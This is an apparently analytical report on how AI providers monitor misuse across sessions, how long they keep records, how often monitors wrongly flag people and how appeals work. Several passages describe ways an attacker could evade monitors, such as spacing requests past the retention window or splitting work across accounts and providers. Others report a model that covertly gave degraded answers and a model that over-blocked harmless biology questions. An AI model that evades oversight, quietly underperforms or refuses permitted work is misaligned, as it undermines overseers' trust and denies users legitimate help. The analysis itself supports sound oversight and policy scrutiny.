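In biology, access depends more on belonging to an institution. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations. The person applying must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI can demand further documents at any time during the access period. It also asks about background checks and other controls on insiders, and about a named person who oversees use of the programme. The institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. A scientist who joins is supervised by her employer as well as the provider, while amateurs and unaffiliated scientists cannot join.

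Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026, the company still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its less capable Opus models while it set up an access programme with the US government, according to *Expanding support for scientists*. When a block applies to everyone in a field, those who can pass an identity check are relieved to have the option, so the loss of privacy is easy to overlook.

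Credentials are also limited evidence of good intentions. Anthropic's September 2026 report included five biology cases in which it banned accounts. The users were working scientists, and the company did not assert that they meant harm, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, adds that they had got round regional blocks and obscured the purpose of their research. An identity check might have exposed their real locations, but it would not have shown what the experiments were for, and a university post would have made the users look more trustworthy.

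### Links between companies

No provider can see all of a plan that uses several companies' models, such as the combinations that Jones and colleagues studied. Joining the companies' records would help, but each company would also learn which other companies' models a person uses.

Customers make some of these links themselves. Organisations that use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud must connect their cloud accounts to an Anthropic account, and prove that they control them, before they can join Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. Anthropic then knows that the accounts belong to one verified organisation. Identity checks could also link accounts across companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the contractor Persona, which receives documents from anyone who verifies with both, so matching that person's two accounts would be technically easy. Anthropic says its contracts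 allow such partners to use the data only for verification and fraud prevention.

Much less is public about what providers tell one another about suspects. Anthropic says that it shared intelligence from the operations in its September 2026 report with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", and OpenAI had tipped it off about the propaganda operation in Kenya. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reported that, in another case, which involved research on targeting US naval forces, Anthropic banned the account and passed intelligence about its user to government authorities. These reports do not show whether the information shared includes names, payment details or passages from conversations, so a person whom one company bans by mistake cannot tell from them whether another company has received her name.

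## Deciding how long to keep records and who may read them

After a provider links the freight company administrator's sessions, her privacy depends on how long the provider keeps the text and who can read it. Providers tend to advertise one retention period, most often 30 days, but their policies include several. Some of the longest apply to people whose conversations an automated system has flagged, rightly or wrongly.

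### What four companies state

The table shows the main rules as of November 2026 (June for OpenAI's business terms). Anthropic's figures come from three of its pages: *How long do you store my data?* for consumers, *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses and *API and data retention* for ZDR. OpenAI's terms for organisations come from its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* page. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* compares the consumer rules of all four companies. The entry on who may read OpenAI's ZDR traffic comes from *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. A dash means that these documents do not cover the point.

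| Account | How long the text lasts | What can last longer | After opting out of training | Who may read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged text, 2 years; safety scores, 7 years; de-identified training data, 5 years | Monitoring continues; flagged chats can still train safety models | A few training staff, without account details; safety reviewers |
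| Anthropic, business and API | API: up to 30 days. Apps: until deletion, then up to 30 days | Flagged text, 2 years; safety scores, 7 years | No training without permission; monitoring continues | For the most capable models, a small set of approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, ZDR | Not stored after the reply | Flagged text, 2 years; results of safety checks | As above | — |
| OpenAI, consumer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | De-identified text; text needed for legal or security reasons | Abuse monitoring continues | Human reviewers, in some cases |
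| OpenAI, business and API | API abuse logs: up to 30 days by default; qualifying organisations can choose a period | — | No training by default; abuse monitoring continues | — |
| OpenAI, ZDR | Not stored after processing | — | No training by default | No staff, except where federal law requires it |
| Google, consumer | Up to 72 hours if the user turns Keep Activity off | Chats that people have reviewed, 3 years, even if the user deletes them | Some human review continues | Reviewers, including contractors, who see chats without the account |
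| Microsoft, consumer | — | — | Review of suspected violations continues | Human reviewers, with no complete opt-out |

Google and Microsoft also sell zero data retention or something close to it, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, which advises buyers to check the terms for each product.

At all four companies, safety monitoring still applies to consumers who opt out of training. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, compared Anthropic's January and July 2026 privacy policies. Both let the company use flagged conversations to improve detection and advance safety research, even if the user has opted out. If the administrator asked her questions on a personal account and a classifier misjudged one of them, she could lose control over how that conversation is used as well as how it is stored.

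Anthropic may keep the safety score for five years longer than the text behind it. In the third year, a reviewer could still see that software had rated a session as dangerous, but nobody could reread the session to check, so a wrong score would be harder to correct.

Some business customers' records are also kept for longer. Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organisation's compliance staff see its employees' activity. Some of this activity comes from apps that run on employees' machines, such as Claude Code, and Anthropic stores those transcripts for six years unless the organisation sets another period. An employee who knows only the 30-day figure could badly underestimate how long her employer can read her sessions.

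ZDR also does not cover jobs that customers submit in batches, which Anthropic stores for 29 days, or the agents Anthropic hosts, whose transcripts last until the customer deletes them. A customer with ZDR gets no error message when using these features. Anthropic's pages are also inconsistent about how long it keeps ordinary API customers' data. According to one, Anthropic deletes it automatically within 30 days. According to another, Anthropic does not retain conversations by default, except for its most capable models. A customer who reads both can't tell whether a monitor has a month of text to link or no text at all.

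### What usage policies leave undefined

Retention rules often refer to flagged content, so a reader would expect the usage policies to define a flag. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists prohibited uses and states that a Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring. It forbids coordinating malicious activity across accounts, opening extra accounts to avoid detection, and using a different account after a ban. Anthropic can enforce these rules only by linking accounts. Penalties can include a warning, slower service, suspension and termination.

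The current policy lets Anthropic act if it suspects that a user may have broken the rules, whereas an older version let it act if it learned that a user had. The current standard fits cross-session monitoring, which relies on inference, but a user can lose an account over a mistaken inference. In July 2026, Anthropic's transparency page still used the older standard.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed its specific criteria for judging activity unsafe, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Anthropic's support page on appeals lists "repeated violations" as a ground for a ban but doesn't specify how many. In an older description, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, Anthropic wrote that it tracked violations per user and triggered reviews using "rules and thresholds that we continually refine". Anthropic could therefore change the thresholds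 without notifying the people they applied to.

These gaps affect many people. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The total includes bans for other violations, such as opening an account from an unsupported country, so it does not measure misuse.

Providers have a good reason to keep exact thresholds secret, because the intruder at the freight company would otherwise stay just below them. But providers withhold more than this reason justifies. Without helping the intruder much, they could state whether a flag requires one suspicious session or several, whether a colleague's requests count against an employee, and how long an old flag affects later decisions. The administrator could then judge what she was agreeing to.

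### The rule of 9 June 2026

Anthropic introduced its strictest retention rule with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went to a small group of vetted organisations. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and responses from these "Mythos-class" models, and from later models of similar capability, for 30 days. The rule applied even to customers with zero data retention (ZDR) and to those who used the models through another company's cloud. Three days later, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to both models, but the rule remained in place when access resumed.

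The rule applies to a *workspace*, a section of a customer's account. If a workspace has ZDR, the API rejects its requests to the covered models until an administrator turns on retention and accepts the terms. ZDR remains available in the customer's other workspaces and for older models. The freight company could therefore keep its payroll work under ZDR, but only with a weaker model.

The help page that accompanied the rule, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, justified it mainly by the need to link requests. According to the launch announcement, the data would also help Anthropic discover new kinds of attack and catch fewer harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic promised not to use the data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety.

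The June help page also limited access. Employees could read a conversation only if it had been flagged for "potential serious harm" or if the customer asked in writing. Only a small set of approved reviewers could do so, using tools that prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading the text. A tamper-proof log recorded each time somebody opened a record, and reviewers could not suppress the entries. Anthropic automatically deleted records after 30 days unless they were part of a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them.

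Such a log deters curious employees and helps show afterwards who read what. It does not stop employees from reading records without justification, and it protects customers only if someone with an interest in their privacy checks it. Eligible organisations can also keep their own audit logs and manage their own encryption keys.

Anthropic published a technical white paper alongside the rule, describing the threats the company was concerned about and the privacy controls. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), the white paper also explained when Anthropic would keep data beyond 30 days. The help page linked to the white paper in June and July, but the October version does not mention it.

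Customers who used the models through Amazon's cloud received conflicting accounts of where the data went. According to the June help page, it was kept in "your AWS environment", while later versions of the page gave the location only as AWS. A Hacker News post quotes Amazon's launch announcement as warning that the data would leave AWS's security boundary once a customer opted in. A bank's lawyers would need to know which account was true, because the data's location determines whose employees could open the records and whose security protects them.

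### How the exceptions changed

Anthropic reworded the help page within seven weeks. The changes look small, but they affect how much innocent text stays in storage.

| | 10 June 2026 | 26 July and 23 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read | After a flag for "potential serious harm", or at the customer's written request | Through a "controlled access path", for example after a flag for "potential harm" |
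| Reviewers' tools | Prevent export, copying and downloading | Not mentioned |
| What outlasts 30 days | Records in a safety investigation, or that the law requires Anthropic to keep | Records that automated systems have flagged, or that the law requires Anthropic to keep |

The last row matters most because somebody presumably has to decide to open a safety investigation, whereas software can flag text without anyone's involvement. If a monitor wrongly flagged the administrator's Thursday question and no one reviewed the flag, Anthropic would delete her text after 30 days under the June wording. Under the July wording, the flag alone would exempt her text from that deletion, and Anthropic's general rule for flagged content would let the company keep it for up to two years. Each false positive would then keep a user's text in storage longer, and a stranger may also read it.

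The first row changed in a similar direction. In June the page gave two occasions for human review. Later versions add "for example", which leaves room for others, and replace "potential serious harm" with the broader "potential harm". However, they also state more firmly that no employee can read retained conversations by default.

Anthropic may have changed only how it describes its retention practice. Its general policy already allowed it to keep flagged content for two years, so the July text may have corrected a promise that the company was not keeping or had never meant to make. But the company's pages contradict each other. *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the rule, still had the safety-investigation exception on 24 November. It also describes 30 days as a minimum, as its first version did in June, while the help page presents 30 days as the time when records are deleted.

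A rough calculation shows how much may depend on the exception. If a provider keeps ordinary text for one month and flagged text for 24, and a share *f* of all text gets flagged, then in the long run it holds

1 + 23*f* months' worth of traffic.

If 1% of text is flagged, the store holds 1.23 months' worth of text, about a fifth of it flagged. If 5% is flagged, the store holds 2.15 months' worth, more than half of it flagged. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes by harmless requests. Under the Usage Policy, such a block does not by itself indicate a violation, but Anthropic has not made clear whether it counts as a flag for retention. If it does, and the rate is close to 5%, the advertised 30 days would apply to less than half of what the company stores.

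The general terms for zero data retention (ZDR) also became looser. An earlier version allowed Anthropic to store a ZDR customer's text where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. In the November 2026 version, "misuse" became "misuse or harm". The addition could cover sessions in which the customer did nothing wrong, such as when an agent caused damage by mistake.

### How customers reacted

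The security chiefs of the software company Databricks and the payments company Stripe praised the rule in statements on the help page. Both statements appear in a copy from the page's first hours, which the forum user lebovic posted as *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, but were gone from the page by the next day.

Forrester's analysts stressed that the requirement overrode contracts customers had negotiated and allowed no opt-out. They also warned that any software supplier could switch to a Mythos-class model overnight. The freight company's text could fall under the requirement because the maker of its invoicing software chose Fable 5, even though the freight company might never choose it.

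*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms found they could not adopt them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to carry out its verified tests on Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Its test questions are useful only while they remain secret, and it would not accept somebody else storing them for 30 days. The same article reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but gives no number.

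In its August 2026 risk report, which Axios quoted, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called the measure essential. Its willingness to accept a commercial loss suggests that it believes in the measure, but does not show how many attacks the measure catches.

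Customers' objections often concerned who would hold and read the data. They told Anthropic that each additional company entrusted with data meant notifying their own clients and revising contracts. Many also worked under rules about who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concluded that customers had objected only to the reviewer, never to review itself. That may be true of large regulated firms with trained compliance staff. But the ARC Prize Foundation refused because it objected to exposure of any kind, and nobody consulted the freight company's employees.

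In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which gives customers the option of holding the stored data themselves. Until the system was ready, it offered eligible businesses temporary zero data retention (ZDR) on its Fable models. By late November the offer also included Fable 5.2. It covers only a customer's own internal applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it, for instance after misuse.

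The temporary offer weakens the claim that storing text for 30 days is essential for every customer. Anthropic was willing to serve some businesses for months with only its real-time safeguards and enforcement systems. It may have reasonably judged that those businesses posed less risk, but the same reasoning could support different retention periods for different customers from the start.

### Why 30 days?

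In its fullest defence of the 30-day rule, Anthropic calls for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but doesn't explain why that should be 30 days, and no provider has published how much more misuse it detects with each extra day of storage. The number looks like a convention. OpenAI uses it for abuse logs, and both companies use it as the deadline for erasing deleted chats. An earlier Anthropic policy allowed 90 days before deletion. Google keeps data for only 72 hours for consumers who turn off Keep Activity, although that figure doesn't show how much misuse Google misses among them.

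To justify a period, a provider would first have to state what the records are for, because Anthropic's reasons call for different lengths of time. For linking, the length depends on the gap between the two requests that give a plan away. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such gaps follow an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and long ones increasingly rare. The share of gaps that fit within a retention period of *T* days is then

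1 − e^(−*T*/*g*),

where *g* is the average gap in days.

| Average gap | 7 days' retention | 30 days' retention | 90 days' retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20 days | 30% | 78% | 99% |

If the requests in a pair are three days apart on average, a provider that keeps records for 30 days instead of seven stores more than four times as much text to capture both requests in another tenth of the pairs. If the average gap is 20 days, a seven-day limit would miss most pairs, and there would be a serious case for a 90-day limit. These shares are upper limits on what a monitor would detect, since it can have both requests and still fail to connect them. Providers could estimate the real gaps from operations they have already uncovered, allowing for the fact that they are less likely to have found the slowest ones.

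Attackers can also adapt to a retention period they know. If records are kept for 30 days, the intruder can wait 31 days between requests so that the monitor never holds two of them at once. But a plan that needs ten requests would then take him about nine months, compared with about nine weeks under a seven-day period. This delay is a better argument for a long period than any the companies have published, because it slows attackers who wait even if the monitor catches none of them. It affects only attackers who can't easily use a new account or another company's model for each step, and many of those in Anthropic's own reports could.

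How long Anthropic needs to keep records to discover new attacks depends on how long an unfamiliar technique goes unnoticed. A month of stored traffic lets Anthropic search for earlier uses if it typically learns of a new way around its safeguards within ten days, but if it typically takes 60 days, it will already have deleted the records of most of the earliest uses. The company could publish the typical delay without revealing any technique.

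Reducing wrongful blocks requires keeping the least text. Engineers need examples of harmless requests that the safeguards blocked, and a sample from customers who agree to share them might be enough. This purpose doesn't justify keeping a month of everyone's conversations, the great majority of which never triggered a safeguard.

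## Estimating how many innocent people are flagged

A service can keep flagged text beyond its advertised retention period, so the number of innocent people a monitor flags matters. That number depends on the monitor's accuracy, but the share of flags that are correct depends even more on how rare misuse is among the service's users.

### One misuser in a million

In an illustrative example, a service has 1.2 billion users, and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. A cross-session monitor catches 90% of these misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is far below the 10% false-positive rate that some benchmarks allow. It flags 1,080 misusers and about 1.2 million innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct.

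If *p* is the share of users who are misusers, *d* the share of misusers the monitor catches and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the number of people flagged depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, *f*. Catching every misuser instead of 90% would add 120 correct flags, while halving *f* would remove about 600,000 wrong ones.

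Pramod and colleagues warn that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so the share of flags that are correct on a benchmark is a poor estimate of the share on a live service. Half the conversations in their main test were harmful, and about nine in ten flags from the monitor that read whole conversations would have been correct. If one conversation in a million were harmful, about one in 100,000 of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

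If employees reviewed every flag in the example, they would open the records of 1.2 million innocent people. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 200,000 hours, or about a year's work for a hundred people. Clearing someone does not undo the intrusion, because by the time a reviewer decides that the freight company's administrator was only patching software, he may also have read her questions about a medical test.

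A provider can add a second automated check before anyone reads the text. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the wrong ones. That leaves 972 misusers and about 12,000 innocent people, so roughly 7.5% of the remaining flags are right. The flags are much more accurate than before, but the provider misses another 108 misusers, and reviewers would still read the records of about twelve innocent people for every misuser.

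A published false-positive rate can also hide how much material human reviewers read. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a detector with three possible outcomes, one of which is referral to a reviewer. The same run has a false-positive rate of 11.7% or 1.51%, depending on how the three outcomes are reduced to two. The detector sent 68.5% of the test traffic to a reviewer, which neither rate shows. A provider that wants outsiders to judge the loss of privacy should therefore also publish how many people's records its staff open.

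### Why a second check may remove few errors

The 7.5% figure assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. If so, each check multiplies the odds that a flag is right by its detection rate divided by its false-positive rate. The first multiplies them by 900 and the second by 90, which turns odds of one to a million into about one to twelve. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) derive this rule for two-stage checks in *Agentic Security* and add that the second stage stops helping once the errors correlate.

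The checks' errors are likely to be correlated when both read the same text. If the administrator's question looks like an intruder's to one model, it will probably look that way to another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation among language models that judge the output of other systems. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so ten judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among highly accurate frontier models, even when they came from different companies.

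*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes, which is a problem for a provider that builds both checks from its own models. Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automated judge were wrong on many of the same cases, so passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains.

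A correlation of 0.21 sounds modest, but it does great damage when errors are rare. Suppose the second check, used alone, would wrongly flag 1% of all innocent users. If *a* and *b* are the two false-positive rates and *r* is the correlation between the errors, the chance that both checks wrongly flag the same innocent person is

*ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)).

With *a* = 0.001, *b* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.21, the second check confirms about 67% of the wrong flags instead of 1%, so about 800,000 innocent people would remain in the queue for human review instead of 12,000. The judges that Hossain and colleagues tested had a different task, so a real monitor's correlation could be higher or lower, and a provider has to measure it before relying on a second check.

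The second check can do better if it has evidence the first one lacked. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber uses to monitor its employees' AI agents. A quick check picks out suspicious sessions, then a second model can inspect the source code of the tools involved and look up company policies and known attacks. The system raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks in a benchmark, but when Uber used it in practice, human analysts judged 49% of its alerts false. Another 17% were correct but involved harmless activity, mostly Uber's own security staff testing its defences.

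The two results are compatible. A monitor that wrongly flags about 1% of harmless tasks on average could still get through 260 of them without an error, and at Uber's 10,000 sessions a day the same rate would produce about a hundred false alarms. Uber also had an advantage that a public AI service lacks, because its employees leaked passwords and other credentials fairly often, so there were real incidents to detect.

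For an AI provider, extra evidence might mean a user's payment records, employer or identity documents. Using it would mean fewer strangers read innocent people's conversations, but the provider would have to hold more information about everyone it checked.

### Smaller groups and longer histories

The share of correct flags rises quickly when misuse is more common. The table uses the same detection and false-positive rates as the example.

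| Misusers among users | Flags that are right, one check | Two independent checks | Two checks with errors correlated at 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 7.5% | 0.12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 45% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 89% | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 99% | 55% |

The bottom row could describe a verified programme with 10,000 security researchers, ten of whom are misusers. One check would flag nine misusers and about ten innocent members, so nearly half of the flagged members would be misusers. But these researchers routinely do work that looks suspicious. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would flag about 500 innocent people along with the nine misusers. Verification should also keep some misusers out, which would further reduce the share of flags that are correct. A small programme therefore makes flags more reliable only if the provider adjusts the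 monitor to its members' normal work.

Time works against the innocent user. A rate of 0.1% per account is very different from 0.1% per request, because somebody who sends ten requests a day gives the monitor 300 chances a month to make a mistake. If each request carries the same independent risk *f*, the chance of at least one wrong flag in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of requests and its errors are independent, an innocent user who sends about ten requests a day has a 26% chance of being flagged at least once within a month and an 84% chance within six. To keep the monthly rate per account at 0.1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one request in 300,000. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the provider states whether it applies to requests or accounts, and over what period.

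A provider could wait for, for example, three flags in a month before acting. Under the same assumptions, only 0.4% of ordinary innocent users would reach that threshold. But if the provider wrongly flagged 2% of a security researcher's requests, she would reach it in 94% of months. Real errors are also likely to affect the same people repeatedly, because each person's requests tend to be similar.

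OpenAI has used such escalation in Codex, its coding tool. According to the practitioner's guide *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), repeated flags could lead OpenAI to send all of an account's requests to a less capable model until the user joined its verified programme or the restriction ended. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI said it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases. This would be easier on people whose work keeps triggering the monitor, but misuse split into harmless-looking requests is designed to pass request-level checks.

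### Groups that monitors misjudge

Security researchers are the clearest example of innocent users being flagged. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems may mistake penetration testing, vulnerability research and malware analysis for attacks, and offers identity verification as a remedy. *Guardian False Positive Crisis* (2026), another practitioner's account, reports waits of several weeks for verification and one case in which false positives blocked the verification process.

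Anthropic knowingly accepted that its Fable 5 model would wrongly block some biologists' requests. It blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. An update in August 2026 reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests, so most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary by Anthropic's own later standard.

A small independent test by seconds0 found that students could run into the same safeguards. Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, including every one on high-school biology and 73% of those on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. An average block rate across all users would hide these differences. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, had trouble getting the model to accept even a greeting. In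 these cases the safeguard blocked a request, which does not necessarily lead to human review or count against the account.

There is less data on errors affecting journalists and novelists, but linking their requests could make them more likely to be wrongly flagged. Over several months, a crime writer might ask which poisons are hard to detect, how long a pathologist takes to issue a report and how police trace a phone. Each question is ordinary, but together they look like a plan for a real murder, even though the writer is plotting a fictional one. A journalist investigating arms smuggling would leave a similar trail.

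Monitors that look for hijacked accounts also tend to wrongly flag people whose work has changed. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) tested methods for detecting hijacked business accounts. Of one method's 138 false positives, 109 were legitimate businesses that had changed their content, language or target country. Adding a stage that drew on further knowledge cut the false positives to 41, but 32 of those had the same cause. The method with the fewest false positives, 20, missed 31 of the 50 hijacked accounts.

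Monitors can also flag people whose harmful requests the AI refused. Pramod and colleagues changed harmful conversations so that the AI agent refused at the first harmful step. Most of the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these conversations. Some people who make such requests mean harm, but others are just curious and drop the matter when the model refuses.

### Bans and successful appeals

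Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals it upholds. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and its later editions. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign page that cites Anthropic's report.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
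| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 25 times as many bans as in the previous six months, and the success rate of appeals tripled. The company may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully or banned people for different reasons. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

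These figures don't give an error rate either. Only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. If the 42,000 bans Anthropic reversed were its only mistakes, 0.4% of bans were mistakes. If mistakes were as common among all bans as successful appeals were among all appeals, about 1.2 million bans were mistakes. That is probably too high, because operators of fake accounts have little reason to appeal, but some innocent people also give up or lose their appeals. The figures leave out people who were flagged and had their conversations read by Anthropic staff but were not banned.

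OpenAI's European totals can't be read as a number of people. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the separate spreadsheets containing these figures list warnings under suspensions and count several actions on one piece of content separately.

In a notice from 5 June, reproduced in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), OpenAI wrote that an issue had caused accounts to be "incorrectly suspended" and that it was restoring them. On OpenAI's forum, rvarella complained in *Account Deactivated* that the company was denying appeals without explanation despite such a fault. A reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and asked affected users to open a support ticket. If the complaint is accurate, the appeals process failed in cases where the mistake should have been easiest to find.

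### What a flagged person needs

Flagged people need to be notified before they can contest the decision. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) states that the company "may" notify users of enforcement and give details and reasons. The company doesn't commit to doing either, and the statement doesn't cover users who are cleared after an employee reads their conversations. A provider could notify these users after the review ends, when notice could no longer disrupt an investigation.

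The notice has to give reasons specific enough to answer. The freight company's administrator can't respond meaningfully to "You violated our policies." If the provider named the two sessions and the suspected type of misuse, she could show the maintenance order that explains them. For API customers, Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* links warnings to thresholds across the customer's entire account, so a developer with thousands of users also needs to know which of them caused the warning.

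Before a provider closes an account, a person with the authority to overturn the flag should decide whether to close it. European law restricts some decisions made by software alone. To judge the flagged passages, that person also has to read the history around them, and the provider can limit how much more they read by letting the user choose what else to show.

The appeal should go to somebody who did not make the original decision. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, an OpenAI subscriber describes getting only automated replies to appeals, with no specific reason and no sign that a human had looked at the case. This is one person's account, but a provider could prevent such doubts by confirming that a human had decided. Anthropic has an appeal form for banned users and lets members of a suspended organisation request a review. It also warns on its support page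 that replies are taking longer than normal, which can harm someone who needs the account for work.

Designs that hide text from the provider make appeals harder. Under Private Safety Processing, a customer can choose to share relevant information with OpenAI when appealing. An innocent business may have to give up some of the privacy it was promised to clear its name. An employee is in an even weaker position, because her employer holds the records and may not want to share them.

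### Explaining a flag without exposing the monitor

The more a provider tells people about why it flagged them, the more attackers learn about avoiding the next flag. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard against certain work on developing AI models. According to Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, the model gave people doing such work worse answers without telling them. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

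Anthropic then promised to make the safeguard visible and send flagged requests to another model. Leodex reports that the visible version will produce more false positives. This is likely because people who can see when a safeguard responds can find its limits by trial and error, so the provider has to block a wider range of requests. The hidden version may have affected fewer innocent people, but they could not know that their results were unreliable, so they could not appeal.

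A provider can reduce the conflict by telling users which sessions were flagged while keeping the detection method secret. The intruder at the freight company already knows what he asked on Monday and Thursday, and he can infer from a ban that something gave him away, so naming the two sessions would help him little. Revealing the score, the threshold or the signals that linked his accounts would help him much more. The innocent administrator rarely needs those details, because her defence depends on what she was doing.

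Some flags depend on secret details, such as when a provider has wrongly linked two people's accounts. Naming the other account would expose its owner, and naming the signal that connected them would help attackers avoid it. An independent reviewer could examine the link on the user's behalf and tell them only whether it was sound. If the provider suspects a stolen login, it should send the notice to a contact outside the account, or the intruder may read it before the administrator does.

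## What stored and linked histories expose

Stored histories can harm users whom a monitor never flags, as well as the people those users write about. Some harms require only storage. For example, a thief can copy a provider's records even if sessions are not linked and reviewers follow strict rules. Other harms arise mainly when someone links separate sessions or reads the text, and a provider can reduce those even if it stores everything.

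| Harm | What is enough to cause it | What makes it worse | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference of private facts | One revealing conversation | Linking sessions | Earlier deletion, keeping sessions apart |
| Theft, or sale when a company fails | Stored text | Names, scores and links stored with it | Earlier deletion, storage outside the provider |
| Misuse by staff | Access to stored text | Histories that staff can look up by person | Access limits, logs that somebody checks |
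| Use for new purposes | Stored text or flags | Human review under looser rules | Purpose limits that the provider cannot change alone |
| Self-censorship | A belief that somebody may read | News of bans and police reports | Limits that users know about and trust |
| Exposure of third parties | Stored text | Linking users who mention the same person | Earlier deletion, removing details before storage |

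### What a history reveals that no message states

Suppose the freight company's administrator asks the model in March whether a nausea tablet is safe to take with a vitamin supplement. In April she asks how the company's leave policy treats recent hires, and in May she asks for help comparing two-bedroom flats. She never mentions a pregnancy, but anyone who reads the sessions together will suspect one, and with customer-held storage that reader could be her employer.

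Language models can draw such conclusions about very large numbers of people. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested nine models on comments from the discussion site Reddit. The models guessed the writers' personal attributes, such as location, age, occupation, income and marital status. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. It got 86% of locations right without a list of places to choose from. The correct answers came from human labellers, who could also see which forums a person had posted in, so the score measures agreement with the labellers' judgments rather than with verified facts.

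A profile built this way will often contain a mistake. If a model makes eight guesses about each person at that accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets all eight right for only about 29% of people. Wrong guesses can do harm too. Even if the administrator was asking for her sister, an employer who suspected she was pregnant might pass her over for a promotion.

Unlike a collection of old posts, a chatbot can ask questions. In a further experiment, the same researchers had a model steer conversations with simulated users towards answers that revealed personal attributes. It inferred 59.2% of the attributes correctly, including 67.9% for sex and 49.6% for age. The experiment shows that a chat that seems ordinary can be used to collect personal information, although a misuse monitor does not steer conversations.

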